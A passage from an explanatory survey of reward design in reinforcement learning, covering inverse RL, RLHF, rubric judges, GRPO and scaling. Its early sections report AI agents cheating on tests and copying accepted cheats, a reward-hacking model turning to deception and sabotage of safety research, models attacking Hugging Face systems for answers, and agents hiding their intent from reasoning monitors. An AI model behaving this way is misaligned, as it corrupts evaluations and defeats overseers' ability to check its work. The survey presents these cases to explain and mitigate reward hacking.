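These figures can't be averaged or ranked against each other, because the tasks and definitions of cheating differ. Gray Swan's figures are the most useful for comparing models, since every model faced the same scenarios. The seven models with the lowest rates were all from OpenAI and Anthropic, so frequent cheating is avoidable with current training methods.

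Whether an agent cheats also depends on what it has seen others do. In Vaid's experiments, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Most agents even copied a cheat labelled as rejected. On a new problem, 70% of agents cheated again if they had earlier seen a cheat accepted, compared with 32% of those that had not.

It is unclear whether more capable models cheat more, as Pan and colleagues' results would suggest. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) gives models coding tasks that they can pass only by cheating, and stronger models generally passed more often. Rogero notes that Claude models were an exception, and that more capable models cheated less on another benchmark, SpecBench. A more capable model has more ways to cheat, but it also needs to cheat on fewer tasks. Which effect is larger may depend on the benchmark's difficulty. This would fit a finding Rogero cites, that some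 models solve standard tasks honestly but cheat on harder versions.

### From cheating to wider misbehaviour

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a model which learned to hack its rewards in training also became much more likely to deceive, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research, although nobody had rewarded it for doing so, as Rogero recounts. Further training on human feedback removed the behaviour from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks, so a developer who tested the model only in conversation would think the problem was solved.

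Agents may also go to greater lengths when an easy cheat is blocked. Rogero describes an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI models taking a test attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to get answers. Before this, the models had been exploiting one of OpenAI's internal systems for more than two months. OpenAI fixed the flaws it found and continued the training, which may have reinforced the models' habit of exploiting flaws.

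### Limiting the optimisation

Skalse and colleagues concluded that designers must restrict either the set of possible policies or the amount of optimisation. The usual way is to subtract a penalty from the reward that grows with the KL divergence from the starting model. Gao and colleagues found that this worked no better than stopping early. At any given distance from the starting model, the true score was the same with or without the penalty, though they warn that this may depend on their settings. Both methods avoid the fall in the true score, but they also give up any real improvement further from the starting model. Aouad and colleagues' formula is a guide to the right distance, which should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

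Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, restrict the direction of updates to the model's weights instead of their size. They found that the weights drift in new directions much more when a model learns to hack than when it learns without hacking. Their method keeps only the part of each update that lies in directions taken from clean training. On mathematical problems, it delayed hacking and preserved more of the model's real performance. But it needs a clean reference, and a delay may not be enough in a longer run.

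Another approach is to use several reward models. Suppose three of them give one answer scores of 9, 3 and 4, and another answer 6, 6 and 5. The first reward model alone would favour the first answer, which may score well only because of an error in that model. Judging each answer by its lowest score favours the second, with a 5 against a 3. Aouad and colleagues cite several studies in which such combinations, or other cautious adjustments to the scores, reduced over-optimisation. The method takes more computation and misses some good answers. It also can't correct an error that all the reward models share, which is likely when they are trained on the same data.

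### Better tests and monitoring

Making tests harder to exploit helps. According to the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), all four agent benchmarks used for the two Laguna coding models could leak answers. The developers removed one source of leaks from the test files, then looked for known kinds of cheating with an AI judge and manual checks, and found no significant amount. But checking code may eventually become harder than writing it, and each repair covers only the exploits that somebody has noticed. When Alibaba's Qwen team blocked certain ways of looking up answers online, its agents tried other commands to get around the block.

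Developers can also watch for hacking while it happens. Pan and colleagues compared each policy's actions with those of a trusted policy, but every detector they tried did little better than guessing on at least one task. The reasoning that a language model writes before it answers sometimes describes the cheat openly, and a second model can monitor that reasoning. Rogero warns against using such a monitor as part of the reward, which OpenAI researchers found can teach a model to hide its intentions and continue cheating.

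### Changing the instructions

Asking a model not to cheat is easy but unreliable. In one METR test, a model hacked in 80% of attempts, both with the original prompt and with "Please do not cheat" added. It hacked in 95% when asked to use only the methods the designer intended. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that instructions ruling out particular exploits substantially reduced cheating, as did letting the model give up on a task it couldn't complete, but neither eliminated it.

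Anthropic's most successful remedy for the spread from reward hacking to deception and sabotage was inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt tells the model that reward hacking is acceptable. A model that hacks is then following its instructions, so training doesn't reward it for disobeying them. The method doesn't stop the hacking itself, so the developer still has to repair the tests for the model to learn the intended skill. Nobody fully understands why it works, and later researchers found that misbehaviour can remain hidden until a particular context triggers it. Anthropic recommends the method only in combination with other safeguards.

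Developers usually change several things at once, which makes it hard to tell what worked. OpenAI says it improved both the pretraining data and the grading used in reinforcement learning for GPT-6 Astra. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Sol was a poor starting point, since it had cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested on a common set of software tasks.

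## Learning the reward from human judgement

A designer can train a network to infer the reward from what people do or say, instead of writing a reward function and repairing it each time an agent exploits it. People can often recognise good work that they couldn't describe in a formula. Learning from their judgement is researchers' main answer to the problem of reward design, and developers now train most AI assistants this way.

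### Inferring goals from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that would explain a person's behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell pointed out in 2000 that more than one reward function can explain the same behaviour. For example, a reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, because every policy earns the same return and is therefore optimal. An agent trained on that reward could end up following any policy.

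The most common remedy is the maximum-entropy method, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008. It assumes that people usually choose better options but sometimes make mistakes. In its simplest form, the probability that a person follows a trajectory $\tau$, meaning a particular sequence of states and actions, is

$$P(\tau) = \frac{\exp R(\tau)}{\sum_{\tau'} \exp R(\tau')}$$

$R(\tau)$ is the total reward along the trajectory, and the sum covers all the trajectories the person could have followed. Suppose a commuter has two routes to work and takes the short one on nine days out of ten. With a reward of zero, both routes would be equally likely. The best-fitting reward makes the short route worth about 2.2 more than the long one (the natural logarithm of 9). The ten observed choices are about 40 times as likely under this reward as under the zero reward, so the zero reward explains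 them poorly.

This works only if the mistakes are random. If the commuter takes the long route every day because of an outdated map, the algorithm will infer a preference for long routes. Psychologists have found many systematic errors of this kind, including planning only a few steps ahead and giving too much weight to immediate rewards.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that an algorithm can't separate a person's goals from their errors using behaviour alone. They describe a person as a reward $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns the reward into a policy, so that $p(R) = \pi$. For every possible reward, some planner produces the observed policy. For example, a chess player who keeps losing may want to win but play badly, or want to lose and be good at it. More observation doesn't help, because the proof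 already assumes that the algorithm knows what the person would do in every situation.

When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this fails too. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Two very short explanations are that the person wants nothing and simply behaves this way, or that the person is rewarded for whatever they do. Each needs little more than a description of the behaviour, while a realistic account of someone's goals and biases is longer. The realistic account is also about as long as one in which the person has the opposite goals and a planner that minimises reward.

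The argument is partly informal, because program length depends on the programming language. Inverse reinforcement learning is still useful when people are nearly perfect at a task, because assuming small random errors is then accurate enough. But the result shows that designers have to supply assumptions about how people go wrong, which no amount of data can replace. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people often agree on when somebody is being irrational, so they must share some such assumptions.

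### Learning from comparisons

People can't demonstrate everything they want, especially on a robot whose body is nothing like theirs. But they can usually say which of two attempts is better. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained a reward model on such choices. They used the Bradley–Terry formula, which gives the probability that a person prefers $a$ to $b$:

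$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \frac{\exp R(a)}{\exp R(a) + \exp R(b)}$$

This is the maximum-entropy formula with only two options. If $a$ is worth 1 more than $b$, people should choose it 73% of the time, and if it is worth 2 more, 88% of the time. Training has three parts that run at the same time:

1. The agent acts, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains its policy to maximise the reward model's predictions.
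2. A person watches pairs of clips of the agent, each one to two seconds long, and picks the better one. They can also call the two equal or decline to compare them.
3. The reward model trains to predict the person's choices, with $R$ as the sum of its predicted rewards over a clip.

In the best-known result, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do a backflip, land upright and repeat, without anyone having to express a backflip as a formula. The training used 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of the researchers' time. The number of comparisons seems to matter, since *Learning from Observations Using a Single Video Demonstration and Human Feedback* (2019) reports that the same method with 350 comparisons produced only one flip when the aim was as many as possible in eight seconds.

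Christiano and colleagues also tested the method on tasks that already had a reward, which they hid from the agent. On eight simulated control tasks, agents trained with 700 human comparisons did nearly as well as agents trained on the real reward. The results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 human comparisons each, were mixed. In the driving game Enduro, the agent beat one trained on the real score, because the human judges rewarded any progress towards passing another car. In Q\*bert, the agent never finished the first level, perhaps because the short clips were hard to follow. On Breakout and Space Invaders, agents did worse than those trained on the real score, even when a program supplied perfectly consistent judgements. Each result with human judges comes from a single training run, so luck may explain some of these differences.

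The Enduro result shows that human judgement can solve the problem of sparse rewards, since people notice partial progress without having to define it. But it doesn't solve data inefficiency, because the agent still needed millions of frames, even though the judges compared clips from less than 1% of its experience.

Pretrained language models don't have this difficulty, because they can write competent answers before any reinforcement learning. A developer has the model write two answers to the same request and asks a person to choose between them. A reward model learns to score answers from many such choices, and reinforcement learning then trains the language model to write answers that score highly. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and OpenAI used it for its InstructGPT models in 2022 and then for ChatGPT. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and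 colleagues, 2025) describes RLHF and its variants, applied after pretraining and imitation of good answers, as the dominant way to train general assistants. Nobody has written a formula for a helpful answer, so the success of these assistants is the best evidence that a reward doesn't have to be written by hand.

### What comparisons cost and whose judgement they capture

Comparisons were cheap in the original experiments because judges needed only three to five seconds per pair. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons took about five hours and would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for the computing. At four seconds each, 100,000 comparisons would take about 111 hours, but if a judge needed five minutes to read two long answers, they would take more than 8,300 hours. Judging medical or legal answers may also require an expert.

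The choice of judges and their instructions also affects what the model learns. When Christiano and colleagues asked people to favour clips in which a simulated ant-like robot was standing upright, the robot learned much faster than it did from simulated judgements based on the real reward. This useful instruction came from the researchers, so they were still doing some reward design.

A single reward model also hides disagreement. Suppose 60% of people prefer short answers and 40% prefer long ones. The formula then makes short answers worth about 0.4 more, so a language model that maximises the reward will always answer briefly, even for the people who prefer long answers. Developers could train a reward model for each user, but it is hard to tell whether such models are any good. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) compared three tests of how well reward models capture personal preferences.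 Even the best test's rankings only loosely matched how well the reward models performed in use, with a rank correlation of 0.26 when the models selected among finished answers and 0.37 when they guided reinforcement learning.

The same difficulty affects general reward models. Researchers usually measure their accuracy, which *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) defines as how often a model scores the preferred answer higher on comparisons it hasn't seen, with half credit for ties. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports scores from 49.8 to 68.5 for nine reward models, but the language models trained with them all scored between 59.5 and 60.7. The least accurate reward model produced a slightly better result than the most accurate one.

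One reason may be that the test uses a fixed set of answers, while training changes the answers that the reward model has to score. Christiano and colleagues saw this problem when they collected comparisons only at the start of training. Their Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and repeated the same rally forever. The reward model had learned only part of the real reward, and the agent moved into situations where the missing part mattered. Collecting new comparisons throughout training corrected this. It is also the usual defence against over-optimising a reward model, but it requires people to keep making comparisons until training ends.

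New comparisons help only if the judges can tell which answer is better. Laidlaw and colleagues cite evidence that people can be fooled into approving unhelpful answers. When that happens, training rewards deception. If the judge misses a subtle bug in a program, the model learns from the comparison that the bug is acceptable. Better reward models can't fix this, because they would only predict the judge's mistake more accurately.

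### Rewards written by language models

Language models can do some of the work of designing a reward. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) gave GPT-4 the source code of a simulated environment and a sentence describing the task, and asked it to write a reward function. GPT-4 wrote 16 versions. Eureka trained an agent on each, then showed GPT-4 the best version with statistics on how each part of the reward had changed during training, and GPT-4 wrote 16 more. Eureka ran five rounds of this and repeated the whole process from scratch five times, which produced 400 candidate rewards per task.

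Ma and colleagues report that the resulting rewards outperformed those of human experts on 24 of 29 tasks (83%), with an average improvement of 52%. The 24 seem to include some ties, but the training settings had been tuned for the experts' rewards, which made them harder to beat. The method also used a series of progressively harder tasks to teach a simulated hand to spin a pen. The survey *Weights or Skills?* (2026) describes a similar system, Text2Reward, that matched or beat expert rewards on most of 17 tasks.

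These systems automate shaping, which Popov and colleagues had to do by hand for their Lego-stacking arm, but they don't decide what counts as success. Eureka needs a correct score for each trained agent to choose between candidates, and on 20 of the 29 tasks this score was a simple success test written by people. The search also requires many full training runs, as *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026) points out, so it suits fast simulators much better than real robots.

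Researchers still use the method with newer models. *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026) ran a small version with GPT-6 Astra, using only two rounds of two candidates. *RDA* (2026) replaced Eureka's statistics with a visual analysis of the agent's behaviour, which can reveal a strange way of earning reward that the statistics don't show. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) lists more ordinary failures of model-written rewards, including code based on a misunderstanding of the environment and, less often, shaping that is too weak to help.

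Newer systems have a language model write the test of success. In *SEES* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol read each robot task's instructions and wrote a program to check whether the robot had done it. The robot then trained with that check as a sparse reward. On 900 attempts at 18 simple tasks, four measures of agreement between these programs and the benchmark's official checks ranged from 95.9% to 98.2%. That is impressive for tasks whose success a simulator can report directly, such as whether a gripper is holding an object. But the attempts came from a robot policy that hadn't trained on the new checks. Training on them might lead a policy to exploit the few cases where they are wrong.

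### AI judges and rubrics

A language model can judge work that no program can check. Anthropic's Constitutional AI, introduced in 2022, used a model to judge answers against a fixed list of principles. More recent methods use a separate list of criteria, called a rubric, for each question. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) proposed using rubrics to extend reinforcement learning beyond tasks with checkable answers.

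An AI judge decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and a formula combines its decisions using positive weights for good features and negative weights for faults. Ignoring minus signs, the reward is the weight of the good features present plus the weight of the faults avoided, divided by the total weight. For example, a medical rubric might give 5 points for naming the right drug, 3 for mentioning side effects and −4 for a wrong dose. An answer that names the right drug and avoids a wrong dose, but doesn't mention side effects, scores (5 + 4)/12, or 0.75. One that names the right drug and mentions side effects, but gives a wrong dose, scores 8/12, or 0.67. If the rubric leaves out the dose criterion, the dangerous answer scores 1 and the safe one scores 0.63.

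*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measured how often such judges are wrong. It compared several models' decisions on thousands of criteria with the majority decision of three leading models.

| Judge | Agreement, medicine | Criteria wrongly credited, medicine | Agreement, science | Criteria wrongly credited, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
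| GPT-5 | 92.6% | 4.4% | 93.0% | 4.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 4.8% | 92.1% | 5.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 10.3% | 75.8% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9% | 37.1% | 67.5% | 31.0% |

They then trained a small language model with either GPT-4o-mini or GPT-OSS-120B as its judge. Every 25 training steps, they measured the share of the judge's newly credited criteria that all three leading models rejected. With GPT-4o-mini, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28%. Some of these errors may be chance, since an inconsistent judge will sometimes credit a criterion at random. But chance doesn't explain the rise under the weaker judge, which suggests that the model was learning to exploit it. On a separate medical test, the model trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gains by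 step 450.

A common error was to give credit for a two-part criterion when the answer met only one part. Better judges made the same kinds of mistakes but only about a seventh as many, so this part of the problem should continue to shrink as judges improve.

A flawed rubric is harder to fix. After a model was trained with the stronger judge, the three leading models compared its medical answers with the original model's. They preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but the original's on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without it. Training had made the answers more complete, but also much longer and less accurate. About 90% of the rubric's weight was for including particular content, and less than 9% was for being correct or avoiding faults. Rubric writers can easily list what a good answer should include, but they can't list every way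 an answer might mislead. Knox and colleagues' driving rewards also gave too little weight to what the car shouldn't do.

The experiment used small models and one run per setting, and its final judges were also AI models. Rubrics can also work well with other rewards. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes a study in which training on both checkable answers and rubrics beat training on either alone. AI judges are more reliable when the question is clear. In *EvilGenie* (2025), GPT-5 judged whether solutions to programming problems were cheats, and it wrongly flagged only one solution to the unambiguous problems. The paper warns that larger programs are probably harder to judge.

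### Agents that stay unsure of the goal

All these methods produce a reward that the agent then treats as correct. In an assistance game, the agent knows that it doesn't know the reward. Alan Fern and colleagues introduced the idea in 2014, and Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues developed it in 2016 as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. A person and an assistant act in the same environment and share the return

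$$J(\pi_H, \pi_R) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{t-1} R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)\Big]$$

$\pi_H$ and $\pi_R$ are the policies of the person and the assistant, and $a^H_t$ and $a^R_t$ are their actions. Only the person knows the goal $\theta$, so the assistant has to infer it from what the person does.

This gives the assistant a reason to ask questions. Suppose the person wants one of two things, a correct guess scores 1, a wrong guess scores −1, and asking first reduces the score by 0.1. If both are equally likely, guessing scores 0 on average and asking scores 0.9. If the assistant is 97% sure, guessing scores 0.94 on average, so it should guess without asking. RLHF usually rewards one answer at a time, so a model gains little from a question that would improve its next answer. An assistant in an assistance game also gains nothing by fooling the person, because its return depends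 on the person's real goal instead of their approval.

Until recently, researchers had solved such games only with about ten possible goals or fewer. Laidlaw and colleagues built one in Minecraft with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals, in which the assistant helps a person build a house without seeing the plan. An assistant trained with PPO hardly helped. Most blocks it placed early in training were wrong and lost it a point, so it learned to place almost none. Their algorithm, AssistanceZero, learns to predict the plan and the person's next actions, and searches ahead as AlphaZero does. In simulation, it built about 27% of the house and reduced the number of actions the person took from 200 to 158.

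Real people rated the assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant that imitated an expert and 4.0 for the expert. If someone broke a misplaced block, the assistant often removed similar ones. This is good evidence that an agent can learn a goal while working on it. Laidlaw and colleagues didn't compare it with RLHF, which they considered hard to apply to single moves in Minecraft.

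The designer still has to specify a great deal. During training, the assistant practised on known house plans and earned a point for every correct block. It also needed a model of how people build, which the researchers based on recordings of five people. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that this kind of assumption about human behaviour is unavoidable. If the model is wrong about how people make mistakes, the assistant will infer the wrong goals.

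For language models, Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that one model could play a user with a hidden task while another judges whether the assistant completed it. This would give the assistant a reason to ask questions, but the reward would again depend on an AI judge. Finding the best joint strategy is also computationally intractable in general, according to *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026), which offers guarantees only for more limited cases, such as games about communication.

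### Measuring consequences instead of opinions

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argue that human judgement limits what agents can achieve. An expert who approves or rejects a plan before anyone tries it will reject good ideas that look wrong, so the agent can't learn strategies that its judges don't appreciate. They propose rewarding agents for measured results instead. A health assistant could learn from a user's heart rate and sleep, a tutor from exam results, and a scientific agent from measurements of a new material's strength. People's reports would also count if they described a consequence, such as how a cake tasted.

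They accept that maximising one such measurement wouldn't give users what they want. They propose a network that chooses and combines measurements to suit the user's goal. If the user asks to get fitter, the reward might combine heart rate, sleep and steps. The user would occasionally say how satisfied they were, and this feedback would adjust the network. A small amount of human judgement could then guide a large amount of independent learning.

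Steven Byrnes, who researches AI alignment, objects that this doesn't solve the problem of choosing a reward. If every available combination of measurements would lead a very capable agent to do something terrible, a clever way of switching between them doesn't help. An agent that maximises a user's fitness readings might tamper with the tracker or force the user to exercise. Rewarding user satisfaction is no safer, because an agent can manipulate that too. Byrnes agrees that developers can correct such behaviour today by changing the reward when they notice it, but he expects this to fail once an agent can foresee the correction and hide what it is doing.

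The first part of this objection already has good evidence behind it. Skalse and colleagues proved that almost any imperfect proxy is hackable, and language models do tamper with the tests that measure their work. The prediction that correction will eventually fail is more speculative. It concerns future agents that get nearly all their behaviour from reinforcement learning, and Byrnes himself thinks today's language models are different because they learned mostly from human text. Silver and Sutton present their reward network only as a sketch and don't explain how it would prevent an agent from manipulating the user.

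Measured consequences improve on expert opinion when they arrive quickly and are hard to fake, as in a test of a material's strength. But many consequences that people care about are slow. A tutor may wait months for an exam result, and a health assistant may wait decades to learn whether its advice prevented a heart attack. An agent that waited for such results would have a more accurate reward, but it would receive it very rarely and have to work out which of thousands of earlier actions had led to it.

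## Reinforcement learning on pretrained models

Results that take months or years to arrive make poor rewards. Developers of language models have concentrated on tasks where a program can check an attempt within seconds, such as a maths problem with a known answer or code that has to pass tests. They call training on such tasks reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR).

RLVR starts from a pretrained model, which changes how all three criticisms apply. The model already succeeds some of the time, so it needs far fewer attempts to earn its first reward than a model trained from scratch. It can follow a new goal stated in a sentence and adapt to a new task using information in its context, without any change to its weights. Developers can reward only the final answer because the model needs less guidance on the intermediate steps.

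### From a checked answer to an update

Many RLVR methods are versions of GRPO, the algorithm without a critic that the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. A single update has four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to the same problem, for example eight. It picks each token at random according to its own probabilities, so the answers differ.
2. A program checks each answer and gives it a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong.
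3. The algorithm compares each reward $r_i$ with the rest of the group to get an advantage, $A_i$.
4. It makes every token of an answer more likely if the answer's advantage is positive, and less likely if it is negative.

The advantage is the distance from the group's average, measured in standard deviations:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_8)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_8)}$$

If two of the eight answers are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If only one answer is correct, its advantage is 2.65, so a rare success has a larger effect. The group's mean reward replaces the critic because it estimates the model's current expected reward on this problem.

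The algorithm also limits each update. Let $\rho$ be a token's new probability divided by its old one. The quantity to maximise for that token is

$$\min\big(\rho A_i,\; \text{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big)$$

The clip function keeps $\rho$ between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, once a token in a correct answer is 20% more likely than before, making it even more likely doesn't increase the objective. This prevents the model from changing too much based on one small group.

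The model learns nothing from a group whose answers are all wrong or all right, because every advantage is then zero. If the model solves a problem 25% of the time, 90% of its groups contain both right and wrong answers. At a success rate of 1%, only 8% of groups do, and at 0.1%, fewer than 1% do. The starting model's ability therefore largely determines which problems it can learn from, and developers have to choose problems that are neither too easy nor too hard for it.

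Details of the formula can affect what the model learns. The original version divides each answer's adjustment by the answer's length, so each token in a 10,000-token wrong answer gets a tenth of the penalty it would get in a 1,000-token one. Zichen Liu and colleagues showed in 2025 that this encourages long wrong answers. Removing the division made answers shorter without making them less accurate.

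### DeepSeek-R1 and its successors

DeepSeek made the method famous in January 2025 with DeepSeek-R1, and *Nature* published the work that September. An experimental version, R1-Zero, went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, without training on worked solutions in between. Its reward depended only on whether the final answer was correct and in the right format. On the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, its success rate rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew longer during training, and it began to check its work and try other approaches without being rewarded for either.

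R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, with 32 problems per step and 16 answers to each problem. That is about 5.3 million attempts at roughly 200,000 different problems, far more than any student works through. Pretraining had made reinforcement learning possible on these problems, but the learning still took a great deal of experience. Unlike a trial in robotics, an attempt at a maths problem requires only computing time.

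R1-Zero's reasoning also mixed English and Chinese and was hard to read, because the reward depended only on the answer. For R1, DeepSeek first trained the model on a few thousand readable solutions and added a reward for keeping to one language.

DeepSeek also tested how much the starting model matters. It applied the same kind of training to a much smaller model, with 32 billion parameters, which reached 47% on the AIME. When the same model instead learned to imitate R1's solutions, it reached 72.6%. The small model was evidently capable of better reasoning than it found through its own trial and error.

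Models trained with reinforcement learning after pretraining now do research-level mathematics. GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. It also scored 72.6% on a test of computer-based office work, at about 40 minutes per task. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved the cycle double cover conjecture, which had been open since the 1970s. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) mentions that Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026.

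Outsiders cannot easily tell how much of this ability comes from reinforcement learning. OpenAI attributes Astra to advances in pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment together.

### What more training buys

In reinforcement learning on language models, data inefficiency becomes a computing cost, because the developer can generate as many attempts as it can pay for. *How Well Does RL Scale?* (Ord, October 2025) estimates how quickly that cost grows. It compares two ways of using more computing, which are training the model for longer by reinforcement learning and letting the finished model write more reasoning before it answers, known as scaling inference.

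Ord's main evidence was a pair of charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. A hundred times more inference raised o1's score on the AIME from about 20% to 80%, while a hundred times more reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Ord calculated that, at that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take about 10,000 times more training. The figures read from the chart give about 4,000, but a later chart for o3 supports the larger number. In that chart, a 10,000-fold increase in training raised the score from about 26% to 88%.

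Scaling up reinforcement learning was still cheap at first because developers had spent so little on it. If it costs 1% as much as pretraining, making it ten times larger raises the total training cost by only 9%. Once it costs as much as pretraining, the same increase makes the total 5.5 times larger. xAI suggested in July 2025 that Grok 4 had reached that point. Ord concluded that the cheap gains from scaling reinforcement learning were nearly over, and that another improvement as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would require a million times more reinforcement learning.

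Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replied in February that more inference often does seem a better use of computing than more reinforcement learning, but that the data were too thin to support a figure like 10,000. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of its charts, and Ord had read the slopes from a handful of points. OpenAI also had little reason to make o1's training efficient while that training was such a small part of the cost. Better algorithms and more varied tasks had probably improved the returns since then. In one study that Epoch AI cites, a newer method's scores rose more than twice as steeply as GRPO's, though the study used much less computing than o1 or o3 did.

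Epoch AI also disputed that long reasoning would stay expensive. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve about 27% of FrontierMath's problems. That December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, at roughly a third of the cost. Epoch AI estimated very roughly that costs generally fall by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, and warned that benchmarks may overstate the abilities of small models trained to imitate larger ones.

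Devvrit Khatri and colleagues, mostly at Meta, published more detailed scaling curves in October 2025, from experiments that used more than 400,000 hours of graphics-processor time. They found that the success rate $R$ after an amount of computing $C$ follows an S-shaped curve:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

$R_0$ is the success rate at the start, $A$ is the ceiling, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the amount of computing needed to get halfway from $R_0$ to $A$, and $B$ sets the steepness of the curve. Suppose a model starts at 20%, has a ceiling of 60% and gets halfway, to 40%, after 1,000 hours of computing. With $B = 1$, it reaches 56% after 10,000 hours and 59.6% after 100,000. With $B = 2$, it reaches 59.6% after only 10,000. Khatri and colleagues found that many details of the algorithm mainly change the steepness, while some choices raise or lower the ceiling.

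The curve weakens both sides' extrapolations. Ord recognised that the straight line fits only the middle of the curve, so further training with an unchanged method could bring even less improvement than the estimate implies. But changing the method or the tasks produces a different curve. The 10,000-fold figure therefore describes how two early models improved on one kind of exam, and is weak evidence about returns today. Models released since then have improved far more than Ord's conclusion suggested.

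### Whether training adds new abilities

An algorithm that only reinforces answers the model has already produced might never teach it anything new. Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University tested this in 2025 with a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem is correct. For a problem that a model solves with probability $p$ per attempt,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

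With one attempt at each problem, models trained by RLVR easily beat the pretrained models they came from. With more attempts, often hundreds, the pretrained models caught up and then overtook them. On one set of mathematics problems, a pretrained model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 percentage points ahead after 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training made the model better at finding solutions already within its range, but narrowed that range.

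An example shows how both results can occur at once. Suppose a pretrained model solves one problem in 10% of attempts and another in 1%. Training raises the first rate to 90% and lowers the second to zero. The average success rate on a single attempt rises from 5.5% to 45%. But with 256 attempts per problem, the pretrained model solves 96% of such problems on average, while the trained model solves half.

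One objection is that a model given hundreds of attempts can get the right answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 64% chance of being right at least once in 1,024 attempts. Xumeng Wen and colleagues therefore counted an attempt only if its reasoning was also correct, and the trained model then stayed ahead on the AIME however many attempts they allowed. But luck can't be the whole explanation, because Yue and colleagues found valid reasoning when they read some of the pretrained models' solutions to hard problems, and they saw the same pattern in programming, where a guess rarely passes the tests.

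Other researchers suspected that the training had been too short or too narrow. Mingjie Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science and logic puzzles. It learned to solve some puzzles that the original model had failed in every attempt. The gains were largest where the original model was weakest. On some tasks that the original model already did well, training narrowed the range of problems it could solve, as Yue and colleagues had found.

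A more controlled experiment by Lifan Yuan and colleagues used invented functions that rearrange strings of letters. They first taught a model each function on its own, then used reinforcement learning on problems that applied two functions in a row. The model could then apply longer chains, which it had never practised, while a model trained to imitate correct solutions to the same two-step problems could not. Reinforcement learning had taught the model to combine skills it already had, which would ordinarily count as a new ability.

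These studies used fairly small models, so they don't settle how far reinforcement learning extends the range of problems the largest models can solve. Whether it extends that range also matters less to most users than it might seem. Someone who asks for a proof wants one correct answer and has no program to pick it out of a thousand. A model that goes from solving a problem once in a thousand attempts to solving it nearly every time becomes useful, even if its range is no wider.

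### Checkable is not enough

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives two conditions for automating a kind of work with reasoning models. The pretrained model must contain enough knowledge of the subject, and there must be an exact way to check whether an answer is correct. In June 2026 Patel argued that the task must also take few resources to repeat.

GRPO requires the model to attempt each problem eight or more times from the same starting point, across many thousands of problems. This is easy when the task is to write a proof or a piece of code. A shop's profit after a year is just as easy to check, but nobody can run the same shop through the same year eight times. A developer could simulate the shop, but would then have the same difficulty as robot builders in making the simulation accurate.

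Patel's condition is close to the first item on Irpan's 2018 list, that experience should be easy to generate in nearly unlimited amounts. Pretraining has reduced the number of attempts a model needs, but reinforcement learning still works best on tasks that are easy to attempt many times. AI judges can replace the checking program for some other kinds of work, but they don't make that work easier to repeat. Checking programs also have faults, since models can learn to tamper with the tests.

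### A test of learning new games

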